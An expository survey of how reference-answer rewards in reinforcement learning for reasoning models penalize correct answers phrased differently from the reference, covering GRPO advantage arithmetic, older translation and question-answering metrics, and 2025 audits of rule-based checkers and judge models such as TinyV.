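# Penalizing correct reasoning that reaches a differently worded answer than the reference

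## How a reference answer becomes a reward, and how wording gets penalized

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a method for improving how language models reason. A trainer gives the model questions with known answers, has it work out each one in writing, and rewards it when its answer matches the stored one, called the reference answer, without grading the reasoning. The reference answer is usually a single short string, such as a number, formula, word or phrase. A model can therefore reason soundly and reach the right conclusion, but lose the reward because the scoring procedure fails to match its wording to that string. Under the training algorithms most laboratories have published, the next update also makes the sound response less likely.

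In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies on errors in such rewards. They credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the method popular and report that most open reasoning models now rely on it.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the model receives a question and writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works out the problem, followed by a final answer. Its instructions tell it to put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can find it. A scoring procedure compares that answer with the reference answer and returns a numerical score. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with good scores more probable and those with bad scores less probable.

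*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known run of this kind. At every step, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and over 10,400 steps the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Apart from a reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, the reward on mathematics depended entirely on the final answer. The company deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reasoning was therefore judged only by comparing two short strings, the model's final answer and the reference answer.

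There are three common ways to score a response. One is a rule-based checker, which *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes as a program that extracts a piece of the response, normalizes it and compares it with the reference. It usually returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It takes little compute and is hard to game, but it recognizes only the variants that someone wrote a rule for.

A judge model is a second language model that decides whether the trained model's answer agrees with the reference. It handles many more phrasings, but it takes more computation and gives the trained model a new weakness to exploit. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training for that reason.

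A reference-likelihood reward is computed without comparing answers. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes only the reasoning trace, the trainer appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer after the trace.

### Equivalent answers

Two answers are equivalent when they state the same conclusion for the question at hand. In a simple example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference is 8/5, so 1.6 is also correct, as is the same fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models write much of their mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives an example from outside mathematics. The question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". A model may reply "Quantum physics is not deterministic",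 which is equivalent even though it shares no words with the reference.

Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. "No" asserts nothing on its own, so it agrees with the longer sentence only as a reply to that question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions 0.5π and 90°, which name the same angle in a geometry problem, and 3 hours and 180 minutes, which are the same length of time in different units. A question can also narrow the range of equivalent answers. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3, but it is not an equivalent answer when the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines a checker as a function of the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, which returns 1 if the two answers are equivalent given the question. But the paper treats the question as an optional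 input, and a program given only the two answers cannot settle cases that depend on the question.

Equivalence is easy to confuse with partial correctness. For the question "How many positive multiples of 7 below 1000 end in the digit 3?", the reference answer is 14, so 13 is close but wrong. Xiao and colleagues, who use a graded reward, report that it gave 0.752 to the answer 14, 0.313 to 13 and almost nothing to 94. Giving some reward for a near miss may be reasonable, but that is a decision about how to score wrong answers. An answer of 1.6 equals a reference of 8/5, so it deserves the full reward.

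An answer can also differ from the reference in content and still be acceptable. When asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, a model may answer 13 where the reference has 11. Both are right. Accepting other phrasings of 11 would not fix this problem, because the answer key lists only one of the four correct answers.

A false negative is a correct answer scored as wrong, and a false positive is a wrong answer scored as correct. "Correct" here refers to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this definition is a choice, since a designer who wanted to reward valid reasoning would also count a right answer reached through faulty steps as a false positive.

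False negatives have more than one cause. *TRUER* (2026) describes a case in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer and 10 give the right one. Training that uses the majority's answer as its reference then rewards the 18 and discourages the 10, because the reference itself is wrong. When a correct answer is merely worded differently, the reference is right and the error is in the comparison. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct, and systematic if it also depends on anything else about the question or the response. Rejecting a correct answer for its phrasing is a systematic error, so a model can learn to avoid it by changing its phrasing.

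### From a missing reward to a penalty

Whether a reward of 0 penalizes a response depends on the training algorithm. Some methods train only on the responses that the checker accepts, so a false negative does little more than waste a good example. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared a method of this kind with GRPO. GRPO also makes low-scoring responses less likely, and it did better on two mathematics benchmarks. That is a good reason to penalize failures, but false negatives are then penalized too.

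GRPO samples several responses to the same question, the rollout group, and measures each response against the others. The advantage of a response is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation run over all the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a force that grows with the size of the number.

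Suppose the model gives four responses to the earlier question about quantum physics. Three are correct, but only one uses the reference wording. Xiao and colleagues list three such correct answers and note that a typical rule-based checker would accept the bare "No" and give the other two no credit.

| Final answer | Checker's reward | Resulting advantage | True reward | Advantage with true rewards |
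|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Quantum physics is not deterministic. | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic. | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Yes | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

The checker's rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.43. The accepted response lies 0.75 above the mean, which gives +1.73, and each of the others lies 0.25 below it, which gives −0.58. The true rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, with a mean of 0.75 and the same standard deviation, so each correct response should get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation arrives at 1.5 and 0.5 in place of 1.73 and 0.58. The signs and proportions stay as they are.)

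Training therefore pushes the two reworded correct answers down as hard as the wrong one. The wrong answer receives a third of the penalty it should, and the response in the reference wording receives three times the credit it should. More generally, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* that a single mis-scored response distorts the whole group, because it shifts the mean and standard deviation used to compute every other advantage. Their formulas imply that if k of N responses earn the reward, each of those k has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each of the others has −√(k/(N − k)).

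These expressions depend only on the fraction k/N. A group of eight with six correct responses, two of them in the reference wording, therefore gives the same figures as the group of four, and *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) lists the advantages for every possible split of eight. The result is worse than in the example above when all eight responses are correct and one is reworded. With true rewards, every advantage would be zero because all the responses are correct. With the checker's rewards, the seven matching responses get +0.38 each and the reworded one gets −2.65, the heaviest penalty possible in a group of eight, so the entire update concerns phrasing. The penalty for an unusual phrasing increases as the model gets better at a question.

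The penalty also falls on the reasoning before the answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, when the reward comes only at the end of a response, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage. A reworded answer of five words may follow several thousand words of reasoning, and the update makes all of them less likely. *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for making reasoning more efficient, addresses this problem in its own setting by canceling the penalty on steps it rates as essential when a correct response has a negative advantage.

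Some of the damage to the reasoning should cancel out over many groups, because training reinforces steps that occur in accepted responses and penalizes the same steps in rejected ones, while it only penalizes the rejected wording. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a checker reject correct arithmetic answers that contained a certain formatting mark. The models first dropped the mark and then went on learning arithmetic. However, dropping a formatting mark is easier than guessing which of many natural phrasings an answer key contains.

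Reference-likelihood rewards go through a similar comparison, but they are fractions instead of ones and zeros. Zhou and colleagues take each trace's score and subtract the average score of the other traces for the same question, but skip the division. A sound trace that leads the model towards a full sentence may leave little probability for the bare "No", and so score lower than a trace that leads straight to the short form.

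If the model never uses the reference wording, even its correct responses get a reward of 0. Every reward then equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups with identical rewards silent. *DAPO* (2025), a later variant of GRPO, filters them out and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. This is sensible when a row of zeros means that a question is too hard, but the filter also discards questions that the model answers correctly every time in its own words, because their rewards are all zeros too. Such confusion is not rare. Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, a rule-based checker marked no response correct for 50% of the questions, while language models that re-examined the answers put the figure at 35%.

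### What the score should judge

Trainers reward the final answer to improve the reasoning behind it, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this works. Let α be the probability that a response with correct reasoning earns the reward, β the same probability for a response with incorrect reasoning, and p the share of responses with correct reasoning. In a large group of responses, the average advantage of correct reasoning approaches (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and that of incorrect reasoning approaches −p(α − β)/σ. GRPO therefore favors correct reasoning as long as α is larger than β. Wen and colleagues assume that it is, because pretraining gives models strong logical priors, and that the reward accurately reflects whether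 the answer is correct.

A checker that fails to recognize reworded answers breaks the latter assumption and lowers α. If it rejects the same share of right answers whatever the reasoning behind them, β falls in proportion, so training still favors good reasoning, but less strongly. The effect is worse if careful reasoning tends to end in a full, qualified sentence and lucky guesses in a single word. Suppose that α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, and that the checker rejects 70% of the well-reasoned correct answers and none of the correct guesses. Then α drops to 0.27, below β, and training favors the guesses. These figures are invented, and a reversal needs a strong link between how well a model reasons and how it phrases the result. A weaker link would narrow the gap but leave α above β.

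## Before 2025: several references and equivalence judgments in translation and question answering

Researchers in machine translation and question answering faced this problem long before anyone trained reasoning models this way. A sentence has many good translations and an answer has many good phrasings, but test sets often stored only one. The scores were mostly used to evaluate finished systems, and scoring that rejects many correct answers can still rank two systems correctly if it treats both alike. A training reward, by contrast, compares responses from a single model, which may differ in little except their phrasing.

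### Translation: more references, then different ones

BLEU, the translation metric that Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced in 2002, allowed several references from the start. It counts how many of a translation's words, and its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference. It counts a word at most as many times as the word occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. This limit, called clipping, stops a system from scoring well by repeating common words.

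Suppose the references are "the bank closed the branch" and "the branch was shut by the bank", and a system produces "the bank shut the branch". Against the first reference alone, four of the five words match. The second reference contains "shut", so with both references all five match. An output of "the the the the the" would get two out of five, because neither reference contains "the" more than twice.

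Rewording lowers the match rate more for longer runs of words. Of the four word pairs in "the bank shut the branch", only "the bank" and "the branch" match, whether there are one or two references, and none of the three-word runs match. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four match rates by a penalty for short outputs, so a single rate of zero makes the score zero even though the translation is correct. Researchers avoid this by pooling the counts over a test set or smoothing them, but the reworded sentence still loses credit.

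Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, blamed such failures on small reference sets, not on the formulas, and tried to write down all the correct translations of a sentence. Their annotators typed alternatives for a short phrase, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government", and saved them as a card. They then built longer phrases from the cards, so the number of combinations multiplied. They did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. After all annotators' work was merged, the median Arabic sentence had about 210 billion English translations and the median Chinese sentence about 850 billion. The HyTER score is the smallest number of edits that turns a system's output into one of these translations, divided by the length of that translation.

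Translations that other people produced independently still differed from the nearest entry in these networks by an average of 19% of their length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were small, such as an optional "the" or "that" in place of "this". The team considered two or three annotators enough, and they took 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence.

Dreyer and Marcu also measured how well sentence-level scores correlated with the amount of correction that human editors found necessary. For Chinese, going from one reference to four raised BLEU's correlation from 0.46 to 0.61, and the networks reached 0.71. For Arabic, four references raised it from 0.51 to 0.68, but the networks reached only 0.64. Four references therefore gave much of the benefit, and the billions in the networks did not reliably add to it.

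Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, reworded the references instead of adding more. Human translators tend to follow the word order and structure of the original, a style called translationese, and references in this style favor systems that write the same way. The team had linguists rewrite German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. The team then used BLEU to rank 22 systems from a 2019 English-to-German competition. Agreement with the human raters' ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.72 with the original references to 0.79 with the paraphrased ones. For the 2018 competition, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

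Adding references did not have this effect. A second ordinary translation gave 0.76 alone and 0.75 together with the original, and all four sets of references, two ordinary and two paraphrased, also gave 0.75. The matches with ordinary references came largely from stock phrases such as the German for "he said", and these still count as long as the set includes an ordinary reference. A paraphrased reference used alone leaves mostly matches on content, such as the words for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". In this respect the method resembles later rewards that put weight on answer-critical tokens.

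One comparison of three systems shows how BLEU could mislead training. Human raters gave the systems 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8 points. BLEU with the original references gave them 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which puts the worst system first. With paraphrased references the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, in the right order. Training with BLEU against the original references would have pushed a model towards the style of the system that the raters placed last. But the corrected gaps are only 0.2 points, over a test set of almost 2,000 sentences, and a reward has to distinguish between single responses. The sentence-level correlations of Dreyer and Marcu are a better guide to that, and they are much lower. Researchers have since tried BLEU as a reward anyway, for instance in *BLEUBERI* (2025) for instruction following.

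### Question answering: aliases and human judgments

The usual score in question answering was exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference after light normalization. Exact match marks "Tim Cook" wrong when the reference is "Timothy Donald Cook". Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and accepted every alias listed there. On Natural Questions, one of their three datasets, this raised the average number of accepted answers from 1.7 to 13. For TriviaQA they used aliases that the dataset's creators had taken from Wikipedia.

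They also trained with the aliases. Their system learned from passages containing the answer, which a program found by searching for the reference string. When the program also searched for aliases, some passages previously counted as irrelevant became positive examples.

| Dataset | Exact match (%), original references | Same model, aliases accepted | Retrained with aliases, original references | Correct among 50 added training examples |
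|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 48 |
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 41 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 31 |

Accepting aliases in the evaluation raised scores on all three datasets. Si and colleagues sampled 50 of the newly accepted answers per dataset and judged 48, 50 and 47 of them correct, in the order of the table. Training with aliases helped on Natural Questions, made little difference on TriviaQA and hurt performance on SQuAD, where about a third of the added examples were wrong. One SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club. The reference is "the people's club", but the database lists "Everton F.C." as an alias, so a passage that only named the club became a positive training example.

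A bad alias distorts an evaluation only when a system gives it as an answer. In training, the program searched for every alias, so the bad ones brought in bad examples. These effects are mostly below one percentage point, and they come from supervised training, not reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, however, because a model that samples many answers will sometimes produce a wrong one that the list accepts, and the update will then reinforce it. The sets of equivalent references that trainers have used as rewards since 2025 have the same problem.

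A list covers only the wordings someone put on it. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, had people judge the answers instead. Each rater saw a question, the passage containing the answer, the reference and a system's answer that did not match it. The rater first decided whether the system's answer was completely different from the reference. If not, the rater judged whether it conveyed at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. For answers that failed this test, raters answered two more questions about what was wrong. The team collected 23,260 ratings, and raters found 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. When several people rated the same pair, they all agreed over 88% of the time.

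The 55% includes answers that improve on the reference as well as rewordings of it, because the definition accepts both. For a question about acquired conditions that cause immunodeficiency, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted an answer that added immunosuppressive medication. That answer has more content than the reference, so the two are not strictly equivalent.

The ratings showed a weakness in token F1, a common score that gives partial credit for the words two answers share. "He never graduated from the university" scores 0 against the reference "no", while "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. Bulian and colleagues used the ratings to train a classifier, BEM, from the small language model BERT. BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 76.0% for token F1 and 82.9% for token F1 with a tuned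 threshold. In a comparison of inputs, adding the question to the two answers raised BEM's accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%, so the judgment for most pairs in this dataset did not depend on the question.

The BEM classifier also made extra references less important. When the team kept one reference per question instead of all of them, the best system's token F1 fell by 7.7 points and its BEM score by 4.1. BEM is an early relative of the judge models that trainers began to use as rewards. In a small experiment, it generally accepted answers with additional details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though such details may be invented. BEM's overall error was slight for the best system, where it marked 97.0% of answers correct and human judges marked 96.8% correct. But as a reward, it would do little to discourage a model from adding made-up details.

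### Probability: wordings that compete and wordings that add up

When an answer's score is its probability, equivalent wordings lower each other's scores, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A language model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is also right but not on the list, and then rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". Similarly, when the question was which nation in North America is the most populous, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

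To fix this, they divide the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:", so that an option is no longer penalized for unusual wording. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the dataset that contains the bath question rose from 61.0% to 66.7%. For every model size they tried, the method was best or tied for best on most of the 16 test sets.

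This correction would not help a reference-likelihood reward under GRPO. The correction is meant for comparing different answers to one question, whereas training compares different reasoning traces scored against the same reference. The generic probability of that reference is the same for every trace, so dividing by it scales all the rewards in a rollout group equally. Their mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor, so the advantages do not change.

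Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, doubted that the competition mattered so much. They defined it as the total probability of all synonyms of an option minus the probability of the option itself, summed over the options. The full set of synonyms is usually unknown, but the competition cannot exceed the probability that falls outside the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath" even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle". When the prompt listed the options and gave two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. So in multiple-choice tests it is often enough to show the model the permitted wordings. A trainer who grades answers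 against a reference can request a format, such as yes or no, but cannot show the model the reference without giving the answer away.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, added the probabilities of equivalent answers together. They wanted to measure how unsure a model is about what to answer, as opposed to how to phrase it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to a question, typically ten, and record the probability of each.
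2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster. Put the question in front of both, and have a small classifier decide whether one implies the other and vice versa.
4. If both implications hold, add the answer to that cluster. Otherwise try the remaining clusters, and start a new one if none fits.
5. When every answer has a cluster, add up the probabilities within each cluster.

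Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The first two answers imply each other when read with the question, so they form one cluster with probability 0.9, and "London" forms another with probability 0.1. The semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of cluster c. It is 0.33 here, compared with 0.94 if the three strings are treated separately. The lower value reflects that the model is fairly sure of its answer. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy distinguished the correct answer from the incorrect one in 83% of random pairs, compared with 80% for ordinary entropy adjusted for length.

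Mutual implication is a stricter test than the one Bulian and colleagues gave their raters. An answer with an extra detail implies the shorter answer but is not implied by it, so the two should be in different clusters. The classifier matched human labels on 92.7% of TriviaQA pairs. On another dataset, it matched only 61% when Kuhn and colleagues made the sampling so random that many answers were nonsense. The classifier's mistakes can also make the clusters depend on the order in which answers are compared. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) later gave a theoretical derivation of semantic entropy, which it said the original work lacked.

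Adding up the probabilities in a cluster is the core of paraphrase marginalization. But Kuhn and colleagues worked without a reference answer, and a reward would need the total probability of every wording of the reference. They called that total intractable for free text and preferred entropy partly because it can be estimated from samples. The total can be estimated from samples too, but it may take many of them. If the correct answer has a total probability of 5%, ten samples miss it about 60% of the time, and the trace gets no credit. Clustering mistakes also do more harm in training. If the classifier puts a wrong answer in the same cluster as the reference, an uncertainty report is slightly off, but a reward based on the cluster makes that wrong answer more likely in the next round.

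## Spring 2025: rule-based checkers reject correct answers, and judge models are trained to accept them

In spring 2025, two research teams measured how often the rule-based checkers used in reinforcement learning reject correct answers. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses that a checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were correct. Huang and colleagues found that three popular checkers rejected 5% to 22% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. That spring, several groups also trained judge models to accept correct answers that the rules reject. These judges recognize equivalent answers far better than rules do, but training with them has raised models' scores on standard mathematics benchmarks by only about one to three points.

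### Where a correct answer drops out

A correct answer can drop out at each of a rule-based checker's three steps: extraction, normalization and comparison.

When a rule-based checker extracts the final answer, it gives no reward to a response that states the right result outside the expected box or phrase. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, point out that long reasoning traces also contain intermediate results and answers that the model later revises, so a search pattern has trouble finding the final one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

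Normalization removes differences that don't affect the mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or the choice between two LaTeX commands for a fraction, but it can also introduce errors. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on the training of an open reasoning model, warns that parsing the reference answer directly can alter the expression.

The simplest checkers then compare the two strings. The checker that comes with verl, a popular training library, mostly works this way. More advanced ones, such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify and a checker from the developers of the Qwen models, parse the LaTeX into formulas and test whether they are equal. These checkers can match 8/5 with 1.6, but only if they can parse both answers. The Skywork team relied on Math-Verify after comparing several checkers, but found that it could still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with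 more than one answer.

One example from Xu and colleagues combines several of these difficulties. The problem asks for all positive solutions of log₄ x − logₓ 16 = 7/6 − logₓ 8. The reference answer lists 2^(−2/3) and 8, and a model answered 8 and 1/∛4, which are the same two numbers. A string comparison fails. A program that compares the lists item by item also fails, because it compares 2^(−2/3) with 8. A program that ignores the order must still check that 2^(−2/3) equals 1/∛4. Prime Verifier, another common checker, rejected the answer.

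Algebra alone is not enough when whether two answers match depends on the question, as with an angle of π/4 given as 45°. It does not help when the reference is "any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd".

### How often it happens

Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They kept the responses that had an answer in the required box but were rejected by Prime Verifier, which left 226,000 responses to 95,000 problems. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each answer with the reference. The team counted a response as a false negative only if both models accepted it. They found 87,000 false negatives across 40,000 problems.

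The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract applies it to responses in general. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so the wrongly rejected ones would be around 9% of the total. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed with the two models on 199. This supports the count as a lower bound, but the sample included only answers that both models had accepted, so it does not show how many correct answers they missed.

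The team used Grok-3-mini to sort the mismatches into seven types. Language differences were the most common, followed by formatting and notation.

| Type of mismatch | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 10³ | 1000 |
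| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Some of their other examples are only approximately equal, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. Whether a rounded answer is acceptable depends on how much precision the question asks for. Sometimes the reference is the rounded value. For a problem about two people sharing a job, the reference is 6.46 and the model gave the exact value, 84/13 days. A few of the 87,000 are therefore judgment calls, but the most common types are not.

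The errors continue during training. On 5,000 difficult problems, Prime Verifier's false negatives reached 20% of all responses on average. After twelve passes through the data, about half of the problems had produced at least one false negative (46.7% with one base model and 50.5% with another). That share could only rise because it is cumulative, but it shows that the errors affected many problems, not just a few with badly written references.

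Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected responses from several models, and used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. Two people who labeled 1,000 of the examples, including some from general science, agreed closely with GPT-4o. On responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, precision was at least 0.98 for every checker and dataset. Recall varied much more:

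| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The average recall of 86% that the paper highlights matches its result for the verl checker, which mostly reflects string matching. The other two checkers average 92% and 93% in mathematics, so using either one instead roughly halves the share of correct answers rejected in that subject. In general science, even the best of the three rejects 42% of correct answers.

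The checkers' recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions, which only strong models solve and which tend to have answers that are difficult to match. If so, false negatives will concentrate on the problems a good model can learn the most from.

Rule-based checkers have no single false negative rate, even within mathematics, and the two audits differ on how many rejected answers are correct. In the mathematics data of Huang and colleagues, a judge that guessed at random on Math-Verify's rejections had an average precision of 0.17, so about a sixth of the rejected answers were correct. Xu and colleagues found more than twice that share with a different checker, a smaller model and a different set of problems. Within their data, the share varied by source and exceeded half for a collection of Chinese school problems.

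### What a judge sees and how it learns

Better rules are of limited use outside mathematics. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single number as the answer, which rules can check. For exam questions from many college subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

A judge model has an easier task than the model it grades because it receives the reference answer, along with some part of the response and usually the question. The judges of 2025 differ mainly in how much of the response they are given and where their training examples come from.

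Su and colleagues' judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the last non-empty line of the response. It is told to answer YES if the final answer matches the reference, and NO if it does not or if the response is unclear or incomplete. The two answers may be in different languages. The reward is either the verdict, as 1 or 0, or a graded score based on the probability p that the judge gives to each word. The graded score is p(YES) when the verdict is YES and 1 − p(NO) when it is NO. Both formulas come to about p(YES) as long as the judge puts nearly all its probability on these two words. If the judge then gives an unusually worded answer a 70% probability of YES, the graded reward is about 0.7, while the verdict alone would give 1 or 0.

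To train this judge, Su and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions, using a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to grade the responses. They saved all 160,000 responses with their grades and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the grades, without any human labels. The responses came from a model that was still being trained, so they included the kind of messy formatting that a judge later has to grade.

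When the judge and the model being trained each had 7 billion parameters, training on the judge's verdicts raised accuracy on school mathematics from 43.4% to 63.0%, compared with 58.5% for training on a rule. On the college subjects, accuracy rose from 15.0% to 28.1% with the judge and 26.3% with the rule. Using the judge's graded score instead of its verdicts gave 31.2% rather than 27.3% on the college subjects with one training algorithm, but made no difference with another. A graded rule, which rewarded word overlap between the response and the reference, reached only 44.6% on mathematics, probably because every extra word in a correct answer lowered its score.

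The gap between training with the judge and training with the rule grew with more data. With 100,000 training questions, the model trained with the judge scored 65.0% in mathematics and 35.0% on the college subjects. The model trained with the rule peaked at 63.1% in mathematics with 60,000 questions and then fell to 51.7%, and its score on the college subjects fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. Su and colleagues do not explain the decline.

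These comparisons probably overstate the judge's advantage over the rule. The rule accepted a response only if it contained the reference text, and the mathematics references averaged between 34 and 54 words, so almost any rewording failed. The large Qwen model that labeled the judge's training examples also graded the final tests, which may favor models trained with that judge. GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with the Qwen model's (Cohen's κ above 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). This makes a large bias unlikely, though two language models can make the same mistakes.

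Chen and colleagues gave their judge, xVerify, the entire response so that it could find the final answer itself. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 models on 24 datasets and selected about 37,000 for training. GPT-4o labeled each one twice with different instructions. People checked the harder mathematics problems, the cases where the two labels differed, and every example in the test sets.

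They then added examples to teach the judge that differently worded answers can be equivalent. For mathematics problems, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent expressions of each reference answer. For other responses, a program used more than 1,000 ways to reword the sentence that states the answer, such as changing "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B".

However, the labels for short answers such as names, places and dates train judges to reject correct answers that are worded differently. The instructions required human annotators to check full sentences for semantic agreement and numbers for mathematical equality, but to check these short answers by strict string matching. An annotator who followed them would have marked "Tim Cook" wrong where the reference is "Timothy Donald Cook". A judge can score well on such a test by penalizing the differences in wording that it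 was supposed to accept.

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and used it instead of rules for questions from many disciplines. Writing out the reasoning lets a judge do conversions. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model of this type multiplied 45 by π/180 and concluded that 45° and π/4 were the same angle. When Huang and colleagues tested judges on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the *General-Reasoner* judge did best, with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.86.

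### A small judge behind the rules

Judging every response is expensive. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, each training step produced 8,192 responses, eight for each of 1,024 problems. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge their test set of about 6,100 responses. At that rate, judging one training step would cost about $17.50, and judging a run of several hundred steps would cost thousands of dollars.

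Xu and colleagues reduced the computation by running a small judge model, TinyV, only on answers that Prime Verifier rejects. TinyV takes the question, the reference and the model's answer as input and returns "True" or "False". The reward is 1 if either Prime Verifier or TinyV accepts the answer.

TinyV has 1.5 billion parameters. Its training examples came from the audit and from a larger model, which rewrote correct answers using different LaTeX, numerical approximations or alternative expressions. Language models then confirmed that the rewritten answers were still correct. The team selected 159,000 of the 638,000 examples, half of them correct and half wrong. The balance matters because a judge trained mostly on correct answers would learn to accept answers too readily.

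The cascade added 6% to the time per training step. The team also trained a version that reasons before giving its verdict, which led to similar results, but the training run took 54 hours instead of 19.

| Base model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
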